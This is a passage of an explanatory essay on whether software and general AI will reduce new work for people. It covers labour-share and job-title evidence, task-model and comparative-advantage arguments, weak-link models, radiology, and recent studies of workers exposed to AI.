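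These figures support premise 4 less than they seem to. Growth in the wage bill slowed by 1.17 percentage points a year between the two periods. The smaller productivity effect accounts for 0.86 points of that, or nearly three-quarters. Faster displacement accounts for 0.22 points, and weaker reinstatement for only 0.12, about a tenth. A shortage of new tasks may account for more of the slowdown than this, because new tasks also raise productivity and a lack of them could be one reason it grew slowly.

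### How far to trust the inference

Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated reinstatement as a remainder, so they checked it against more direct evidence for 1987 to 2017. Their four measures of new work included the share of an industry's jobs in occupations with many new titles, and the growth in the number of different occupations it employed. Industries that scored higher on these measures tended to shift towards labour, while those with more robots, more routine jobs or more automated factory equipment tended to shift away from it. The estimates therefore contain information about automation and new tasks, but these correlations can't confirm the exact rates.

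Market power is a more serious problem. If firms raise their prices without changing how they work, profits grow and the labour share falls, and the method counts that fall as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that changing markups could distort their results, but leave the question to later work. The distortion could be large, since Aum and Shin traced about half of software's effect on the labour share in Korea to higher markups.

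The figures for the two periods also come from different data, covering 43 industries for 1947 to 1987 and 61 for 1987 to 2017. Dividing the economy more finely should make both displacement and reinstatement look larger, because fewer gains and losses cancel out within each industry. This could explain some of the increase in displacement but not the fall in reinstatement, which may be larger than it looks.

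### Eight decades of new job titles

Lists of job titles show new work more directly. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 titles that its staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms, and it adds a title once enough people report it. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to find new titles, leaving out old jobs that had only been renamed.

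They also linked the titles to inventions, using software to compare the full text of all US utility patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classified each patent as an automation innovation, an augmentation innovation, both or neither (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). Automation innovations take over an occupation's tasks, while augmentation innovations complement what the occupation produces. A new scanner, for instance, might augment the work of the technicians who use it, while a program that reads scans might automate part of a doctor's job.

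*The race between automation and new work*, a Microeconomic Insights summary by the same researchers, reports that about three-fifths of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties introduced since 1940. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast that counts the jobs machines could do but leaves out new kinds of work. But the jobs in new specialties aren't all additional, because many of the people in them would have had some other job if their specialty had never appeared.

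Autor and colleagues used patents to study where new titles come from and found that augmentation innovations led to more new titles in an occupation and raised demand for its workers, while automation innovations did the opposite. Occupations that received many innovations of one kind tended to receive many of the other too. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used waves of patents that followed breakthroughs two decades earlier, which are unlikely to be a response to current demand for, say, bookkeepers.

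They also found that the harm automation innovations do to labour demand has grown over the last four decades, while the benefit from augmentation innovations has not. This is probably the best historical evidence for premise 4, because it supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that the balance has moved against workers and comes from a different method. However, automation patents include robots and other machinery, so the result isn't specific to software. It also covers only demand for particular occupations, so it can't show how many displaced workers found jobs in others.

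### Counting the people in new jobs

The three-fifths figure has a weakness. The Census Bureau's public files group workers into a few hundred broad occupations and don't give their individual job titles. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, researchers had to assume that 5% of its workers held the new ones.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, avoided this assumption by using what people wrote on their forms. They matched the answers of about 18 million workers surveyed between 2011 and 2023 to the census index, and did the same for the 1950 census. They found that 18.3% of recent workers had a job title introduced since 1970, compared with 33% under the older method. In sales, 45% of the titles were new but only 7% of the workers held them. The three-fifths figure also relies on counts of titles, so it is probably too high.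 The error may be smaller for jobs introduced in the 1940s and 1950s, which have had more time to attract workers.

In 1950, 7.2% of workers had a job title introduced since 1930. This figure covers two decades of new titles and the recent one covers about five, so the table also gives an average per decade. The table also separates titles linked to new technology, such as "wind turbine erector" and "database administrator", from others, such as "drama therapist" and "conference planner".

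| Share of workers | Titles new since 1930, in 1950 | Per decade | Titles new since 1970, in 2011–23 | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to technology | 3.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Other new titles | 3.9% | 1.9% | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| All new titles | 7.2% | 3.6% | 18.3% | 3.7% |

By this measure, new work appeared about as fast in the computer age as in the assembly-line age. New titles linked to technology attracted fewer workers per decade in the computer age. This fits the idea behind premise 3, though the category is much broader than jobs building and servicing technology. Other new titles made up the difference, most clearly in health services, where more than half of workers now have titles that did not exist in 1970.

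The comparison is rough. Autor and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish that new work is equally common in both periods, because employment in new jobs grows at different rates in different decades. Some titles catch on slowly and others disappear. They also used different software to match the answers in each period, and a language model, GPT-4o, to decide which titles were linked to technology. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 95. Even so, if computers had greatly reduced the supply of new work, the comparison should show some sign of it.

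Who gets the new work has clearly changed. In 1950, more than four in ten people with new titles worked in production or clerical jobs, which paid about average. Now more than four in ten are professionals or managers. Among workers with less than four years of college, production and clerical jobs provided more than 40% of new work in 1940 and 1950. They now provide less than a quarter, and health and personal services, which typically pay less, together provide more.

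### Falling counts from the 1980s to the 2000s

Earlier studies seem to show a steep decline in new work. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, Lin (2009) pioneered the use of job titles to measure new work and estimated the share of workers in new titles at three censuses.

| Census | Period in which titles appeared | New titles | All titles | Workers in new titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
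| 1980 | 1965–1977 | 1,152 | 12,695 | 8.5% |
| 1990 | 1977–1991 | 830 | 12,741 | 8.2% |
| 2000 | 1990–2000 | 840 | 30,900 | 4.4% |

The share nearly halved between 1990 and 2000, but Lin also had to change sources between those years. The first two rows use a Labor Department dictionary of occupations, and the third uses the Census Bureau's index, which is more than twice as long. The number of new titles hardly changed. The last period is also four years shorter than the previous one, and dividing by the length of each period reduces the fall from almost a half to about a quarter. Lin calls direct comparisons over time "problematic" for these reasons.

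At least one of the errors probably understates the decline. The Census Bureau added few titles in 1990, apparently for administrative reasons, so some jobs that appeared in the 1980s probably count as new in the 1990s. Without those jobs, the figure for 2000 would be even lower.

Berger and Frey (2015), in *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century*, estimate a much smaller share for the next decade, with about 0.5% of American workers in 2010 in industries that had not existed in 2000. The share was 1.8% in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and 0.2% in Grand Rapids, Michigan.

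The 0.5% figure should not be added to the end of Lin's series. Berger and Frey counted industries, not occupations, so a cybersecurity analyst at an old bank doesn't count. Of the 283 new industry titles they found, they kept only the 71 that came from new technology, such as video streaming and wind farms, and left out others, such as private prisons and flea markets. The Census Bureau also added few titles to its index in 2010. On the other hand, *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century* (Berger and Frey, 2014), an earlier draft, suggests that 0.5% may be too high because new industries often start small. Either way, the figure is good evidence that digital industries employed few people directly in their first decade.

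The Economist gives more encouraging totals of over six million Americans in computer occupations that did not exist before computers, and another eight million in newer industries such as e-commerce, gig work and content creation. These totals built up over decades, so they can't show whether new work is appearing faster or slower than before. Many of the six million write or maintain software, so they belong with the building and servicing jobs of premise 3. Some of the eight million do old jobs in new industries, such as driving passengers who book through an app.

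### Whether software caused the slowdown

The evidence for a slowdown in new work is mixed. Job titles show no clear long-run decline, but labour shares suggest that new tasks have not kept pace with automation since 1987. Even if new tasks have fallen behind, software is only one possible cause.

Industrial robots are another possible cause of the shift against labour. The shift was greatest in manufacturing, where much of the automation was mechanical, and robots reduced employment in the American towns most exposed to them. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robots, factory equipment and routine jobs as measures of automation to check their estimates. Routine jobs include office work that software could do, but none of these measures tracks software itself.

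Imports of finished goods from China reduced American employment but were unrelated to the estimated shift in tasks. Offshoring, in which a firm moves some of its own tasks abroad, was related to the shift because the tasks moved tend to be labour-intensive. Offshoring affected different industries from automation, so it adds to the automation explanation without replacing it.

Weak productivity growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that software hurt workers by being too efficient. If nearly free programs had taken over large amounts of work and done it well, output per person should have grown quickly, but it grew more slowly than in the decades after the Second World War. Slow growth seems to fit better with an economy that had many so-so technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity much, or one that had too few good ideas of any kind.

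Acemoglu and Restrepo consider it possible that advances in hardware and software made automation easier and new tasks harder to invent. They find it more plausible that incentives changed. American tax law subsidises equipment and taxes employment, large technology companies have business models that need few workers, and the government has reduced its support for long-term research, which may matter more for creating new tasks than for automation. If they are right, the slowdown came partly from choices that governments and firms could reverse.

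Demand can also create new work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties but not others. Autor and colleagues found that by 1950 the share of workers with new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that got a factory than in similar counties that did not. There had been no such difference in 1940. The effect is small next to the overall share of 7.2%, but it shows that the amount of new work depends on more than the kind of technology in use.

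The evidence that computers changed the kind of new work is stronger than the evidence that they reduced the amount. Berger and Frey (2016), in *Did the Computer Revolution shift the fortunes of U.S. cities?*, found that new job titles in the 1970s tended to involve routine skills, while those after 1980 appeared mainly in work that required abstract skills. The timing fits the spread of computers. A clerk who lost a routine job in 1990 would have found fewer new occupations suited to their skills than one who lost a similar job in 1970.

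### What the labour share can show

The share of American income going to workers was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century. According to Autor and colleagues, it has fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s, or about a tenth of its earlier level. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The two sources may define the share differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable.

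In the task model, the labour share falls when automation outpaces new tasks. Higher markups could also lower it, and most of the decline came before language models existed, so the latest figure alone is weak evidence of AI's effect.

The labour share doesn't measure the number of jobs either, because workers can receive a shrinking share of a growing total income while nearly all of them have jobs. The Economist reported in September 2026 that American unemployment was 4.1%, lower than in almost 90% of months over the previous half-century. But low unemployment doesn't rule out weaker demand for labour, because, as Susskind points out, weaker demand can reduce pay before it reduces employment.

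## Whether AI could also do the new jobs

Each earlier machine did a narrow range of tasks. An automatic telephone exchange could connect calls but could not take dictation, so a young woman who might once have become an operator could become a secretary instead. A sufficiently general AI could learn to do the secretary's work and also to maintain itself. This possibility is a better reason than the low cost of software upkeep to expect fewer new jobs than in the past, because such an AI could do the new jobs whatever their source.

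The argument has four steps:

1. People found work after earlier automation because they could do the remaining tasks, and the new ones, better or more cheaply than machines.
2. AI will become general enough to do most new tasks soon after they appear.
3. AI will do those tasks for less than it costs to employ people.
4. The tasks left to people won't provide enough well-paid work for everyone who wants it.

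If all four are right, businesses could keep inventing products and tasks without needing more workers.

### From narrow machines to general ones

Susskind uses the term "superiority assumption" for the belief that people will stay best at whatever work appears. Higher productivity and extra spending create jobs only where people still cost less than machines. Even if a traditional candle-maker doubled their output, most candles would still come from factories. As machines take over more tasks, they displace more people and leave fewer tasks in which extra spending can create jobs. Demand for labour could therefore fall long before machines can do everything.

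Economists often build into their models the assumption that people are better than machines at new tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, for example, new tasks go to people by definition, so the model can't test whether new tasks will keep going to people.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, drop the assumption. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small mental operations that never change, and argue that a new job only combines old operations in a new way. Writing instructions for chatbots became a job title after 2022, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things before chatbots existed. An AI that had mastered every such operation could therefore do a new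 job as soon as it appeared.

This plausibly describes many office jobs, but it is an assumption rather than a finding. An AI might manage every small operation in a job and still fail to combine them over several weeks of work.

Restrepo (2025) makes a similar argument in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that computers will be able to do any kind of work given enough computing power, controlling machinery where the work is physical, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without it, and "supplementary" otherwise. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

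Restrepo gives maintaining the economy's infrastructure as one example of possible bottleneck work. If he is right, the argument about maintenance jobs would eventually fail for machines as well as software, because AI would be able to repair both. Agents already fix faults in programs such as Bun, although people still approve the repairs.

### Leontief's comparison with horses

The Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief gave the best-known version of this argument. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming, where tractors eventually replaced them. In a passage reposted by Fabius Maximus (2015), he reasoned that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. In a 1982 article quoted by Conversable Economist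 (2016), he argued that the past might be a poor guide because earlier machines had displaced muscle, while the new ones were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system".

Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to show that productivity figures can be misleading. Suppose a district harvests 10,000 tons of grain a year with 100 horses. Farmers then buy tractors and keep only ten horses, and the harvest stays the same. Output per horse rises from 100 tons to 1,000, even though horses have become less worth keeping. Similarly, high output per worker in a heavily automated industry doesn't show that the industry needs its workers.

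The usual reply to the comparison with horses is that horses could only pull and carry, while people can learn to do other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo make this argument, and their model gives another reason to expect new work. Displaced workers become cheaper to hire, which encourages firms to invent tasks for them. Susskind points out that horses also became cheap, yet firms did not invent tasks for them. He argues that, however cheap horses became, there was nothing left that they could do better than machines on a similar scale.

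People have a wider range of abilities than horses, which is a good reply to Leontief's comparison of workers to horses when the machines are tractors and looms. The reply is much weaker for general AI, which would also have a wide range of abilities. The computers of Leontief's time could do only what programmers had spelled out for them, which is one reason American unemployment is close to 4% more than forty years after he wrote.

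The comparison also fails because people, unlike horses, can own shares in a tractor factory or elect a government that taxes one. Leontief himself wrote that "human beings are not horses", because people can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support family incomes. The average week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which spread the remaining work among more people, but it was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Policies like these could prevent workers from being displaced as horses were, but they would do so by dividing up work and income rather than by making human labour more valuable.

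### Why generality and cost matter more than software

Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, separates two kinds of capital. "Traditional" capital does tasks that people can't do and makes their work more valuable. "Advanced" capital can do the same tasks as people. Every product needs one task from traditional capital and another from either a person or advanced capital. If *ψ* is the share of spending that goes on tasks people could do, and *i* is the fraction of products for which advanced capital does those tasks, then

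labour share = *ψ* × (1 − *i*)

With *ψ* at 60%, workers receive 54% of income when advanced capital does a tenth of the work people could do, and 30% when it does half. Better traditional capital does not change these shares, but better advanced capital pushes people into a shrinking set of tasks. Wages fall towards zero as more advanced capital accumulates.

The difference between these kinds of capital isn't the difference between software and machinery:

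| Technology | Software? | Could it learn most new tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Power loom | No | No |
| Payroll program | Yes | No |
| General-purpose robot, if someone builds one | Partly, but each site needs its own machine | Yes |
| General AI, if someone builds one | Yes | Yes |

The argument from general AI applies only to the last two rows. A payroll program is software, but a clerk it replaces can move to work the program can't do. A general-purpose robot would be mechanical automation by the definition used here, and each one would have to be built. If other robots could do the building and repairs, that work would not provide jobs for displaced workers.

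Even if an AI is general enough to do the new jobs, firms will use it for them only if it is also cheap enough. If an AI needs $200 of computing to do an hour's work that a person does for $30, firms will hire the person.

The fact that AI is software mainly affects how quickly it could take over new work. People may need months or years to learn a new kind of work, and each person has to be trained individually. Once one copy of an AI has learned the work, every copy can do it. So if AI becomes general, people may keep new tasks for less time than they would if each machine had to be built and installed.

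### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some people apply David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage to AI and conclude that there will always be work for people. The principle explains why a country that is worse than its trading partners at making everything can still gain from trade.

Suppose an hour on an AI server can produce 50 contracts or five lessons, while a person can produce one contract or half a lesson in an hour. The AI is better at both, but each lesson it teaches uses server time that could have produced ten contracts, while a person who teaches a lesson gives up only two. Moving one server-hour from lessons to contracts yields 50 more contracts and five fewer lessons. People can replace those lessons by spending ten hours teaching instead of writing ten contracts. The economy ends up with the same number of lessons and 40 more contracts, so it makes sense for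 people to teach while servers are scarce.

This explains why people would have work, but their pay depends on the price of computing. Ten hours of teaching saves one server-hour, so nobody will pay a teacher more per hour than a tenth of the price of a server-hour.

| Price of a server-hour | Cost of a lesson from the AI | Highest hourly wage for a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100 | $50 |
| $100 | $20 | $10 |
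| $20 | $4 | $2 |

The teacher has the same comparative advantage in every row. At $2 an hour, though, the job may not pay for food and rent, may break minimum-wage law, and may not be worth an employer's time to supervise. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived, but farmers had reason to keep them only if their work was worth more than their feed.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that any particular work will be left to people either. If a richer population wants ten times as many lessons as human teachers can give, AI will have to teach too, and its costs will set the price of lessons. Restrepo notes that in Ricardo's two-country example, only one country has to specialise. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods. In an economy with vast amounts of computing power, AI would be in the position of the larger country.

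Cheaper computing would also lower the prices of things AI makes, so $2 might buy more than it does today. Restrepo concludes that wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Wages would stay above zero while the rest of the economy kept growing, so labour's share of income would fall towards zero without workers necessarily becoming poorer. He argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to, and earn their old wages there.

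This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo admits that it fails if people in the zone also need land or energy, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for those resources. He expects AI to ease such shortages by expanding supply. Korinek and Suh, however, find that fixed resources such as minerals worsen the outlook for wages.

Korinek and Suh also find that full automation makes wages collapse. Their result differs from Restrepo's partly because the two models compare full automation with different starting points. Restrepo starts with an economy that has no computing power, in which people produce everything with their own skill. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already earn more because machines are plentiful and labour is scarce, and full automation removes that scarcity. Their starting point is closer to a modern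 economy, so Restrepo's result is limited reassurance for people who are well paid today.

Computing power still looks scarce when measured against human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. These figures can't show which jobs are safe from automation, because an AI doesn't need a brain's worth of computing to draft a contract.

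### Tasks that hold back the rest

Even very capable AI may leave some tasks to people, and those tasks could become more valuable as other tasks get cheaper. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls them weak links, because they limit production as the weakest link limits a chain. In an example from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a computer can invert a matrix, a table of numbers, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

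Suppose AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts for free. If those tasks account for a share *s* of current spending, output rises to

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

times its old level. Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below one, every task is essential. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so with *σ* at 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% larger.

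Jones and Tonetti do the same calculation for all the work that a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at about a third of the economy. Output rises by less than a fifth if *σ* is 0.3, the value they prefer. It rises by half if *σ* is 0.5, and more than triples if *σ* is 0.75. The reassuring result therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which economists can only estimate from the past.

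The last few tasks AI takes over matter more to workers than the first ones. If people must always do 5% of tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that free automation of the other 95% would raise output about 3.6 times with *σ* at 0.3. Nearly all income would eventually go to workers, because the automated tasks would cost almost nothing. If AI took over the last 5% too, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Their examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, so some servicing work could be among the last to be automated.

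The model understates how hard this would be for workers, because it assumes they are all alike and can move freely into whatever tasks remain. An accountant who loses a job may not be able to rewire a house or look after a patient with dementia.

There also have to be enough of these tasks. In the simplest version of Korinek and Suh's model, where a worker and a unit of capital do equal amounts of any automated task, labour stays scarce only while

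share of tasks that need people > labour / (labour + capital)

Suppose machines can do three times as much work as all the people in an economy. People then provide a quarter of its capacity. If 30% of tasks need people, they are scarce and earn more than machines. If automation reduces that share to 20%, some people have to compete with machines for work, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. But if firms then build machines until they can do nine times as much work as people, people provide only a tenth of capacity, so they are scarce again and wages recover.

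Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and conclude that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. In one of their simulations, AI rapidly automates many jobs but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital. The recovery could come too late for many of those affected, as it did for the handloom weavers.

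In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and economic growth to weak links. Economists treat weak links as serious limits on growth, while many people in the AI industry expect growth to speed up within decades or even years. The two groups could agree about everything AI can do now and still make very different forecasts about employment.

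### Jobs that do not come apart

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years have passed, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the United States has a persistent shortage of radiologists, with backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centres.

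Radiologists are busier and better paid than ever, even though AI in their field has advanced. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, and Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* describes AI as already able to outperform doctors in radiology.

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), which Chicago Booth Review discusses, that most jobs consist of tasks that one person has to do together. Radiologists, for example, read scans, but they also compare what they see with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, tell other doctors what they found and sign the report.

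Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan, six studying the images and four on everything else. If the radiologist can rely on an AI's reading, only four minutes remain, and a hospital with the same number of scans needs 60% fewer radiologists. If the radiologist still has to study the images to answer a surgeon's questions and take responsibility for the report, the AI saves no time. The effect on employment depends on whether the hospital can separate reading the images from the rest of the radiologist's work, which a test of the AI's accuracy doesn't measure.

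Radiology is good evidence that technical ability alone doesn't predict job losses, but weaker evidence that AI creates work for radiologists, because an ageing population needs more scans whether or not AI reads them. Tasks that seem inseparable within a job now may also not stay that way. Telephone companies reorganised much of their business to do without operators, and hospitals could reorganise too if AI became reliable enough and could legally sign reports.

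### When customers want a person

Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them. Radiology is not a very good test of this, since many patients never meet the radiologist. Susskind gives the examples of tailoring, cooking and caring for the sick. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may choose to keep human priests and judges, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when AI can technically do everything.

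If households always spent 20% of their income on services that only people could provide, that spending would grow as fast as the economy, and most of it could go to workers. The labour share could not then fall to zero. Restrepo reaches the opposite conclusion because he assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human contact. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available, and whether parents would refuse a sick child better medical care because it lacked the human touch.

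Restrepo is more convincing about medicine than about therapy or live music, where customers may be paying partly for a person's presence. Many bank customers stopped visiting tellers once they had an app, which suggests that convenience can matter more than human contact. A preference for people will support many jobs only if customers keep paying for human service when the alternative is cheaper and better.

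### Evidence from workers exposed to AI

Economists call an occupation "exposed" to AI if AI could do, or greatly speed up, a large share of its tasks. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, these occupations should be shrinking compared with others.

Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale compared how the mix of occupations in the American economy changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with how it changed after computers and the internet arrived. The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT, but the speedup began before its release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise. A comparison this broad would detect a large disruption but could miss serious losses in a few occupations or among young people.

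In the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Rost and Stephany report in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) that the study's 2026 version also shows a substantial relative decline among these workers and no comparable gap among experienced ones.

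Other researchers doubt that AI is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. According to Rost and Stephany, Lambert and Schindler found that the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be those that people can do from home. The link between AI and the fall in junior hiring weakened when they considered both factors together. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after allowing for working from home and the recession, which they consider the main cause of the decline. Ando and colleagues studied 110 economies and found that job advertisements fell in occupations more exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

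Danish evidence is more reassuring. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average. Their earnings and hours hardly changed, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. The survey mostly captured people using chatbots to help with their own work, and it predates AI agents that can carry out long tasks.

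Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some read that the work was standardised, and others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers in the second group were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, and attached slightly more importance to human oversight. This suggests that beginners are at risk because of the simple tasks they usually do rather than their age.

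Before the experiment, the managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire fewer beginners and more experienced people. The managers expected to hire fewer of both, with a larger fall for beginners. These are survey answers, not hiring decisions, but most people who answer this survey run their firms or sit on the board. If they hire as they expect to, AI will not simply move jobs from junior to senior staff.

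The losses remain hard to see across the American economy. Semafor noted in September 2026 that some people blamed AI for a lull in white-collar hiring, while the job market was very strong for workers without college degrees. Together, the studies make it likely that beginners in some exposed occupations have found it harder to get hired, but their findings differ on how much of this AI caused.

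### Why small effects so far do not settle the question

Much of this evidence describes earlier AI systems and firms that had barely reorganised around them. Brookings notes that computers and the internet took decades to change work, and that firms that redesign whole processes may pose a bigger risk than workers who use chatbots. About three-quarters of the tasks that businesses gave to Anthropic's Claude through its programming interface already involved automation, compared with about half of ordinary chatbot use.

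Forecasts vary widely, even for the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, describes modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years.

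Some pessimistic models also predict small effects in the early stages. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, and lowers them only after labor stops being scarce. Restrepo's model shows how this could happen in a single occupation. When AI can do most of a job, the people who do the rest may earn a premium, which disappears once AI can do that too. Radiologists' high pay is therefore consistent with AI eventually replacing them, as well as with AI never doing so.

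Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation continues at its historical pace. Their three cases differ only in whether AI eventually automates everything, leaves a few tasks to people, or keeps approaching full automation without reaching it. Income per person follows almost the same path for 75 years in all three. Capital's share of income eventually reaches 100% in the first case, falls to zero in the second, and stays near its present level in the third.

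A more useful early sign would be how long new tasks continue to require human workers. If firms still need people for a new kind of work ten years after creating it, the old pattern is continuing. If AI usually takes over such work within a year or two, new tasks will no longer provide lasting jobs, even if total employment still looks healthy. The studies of exposed workers can't show which is happening, because they follow occupations that already existed when ChatGPT appeared.
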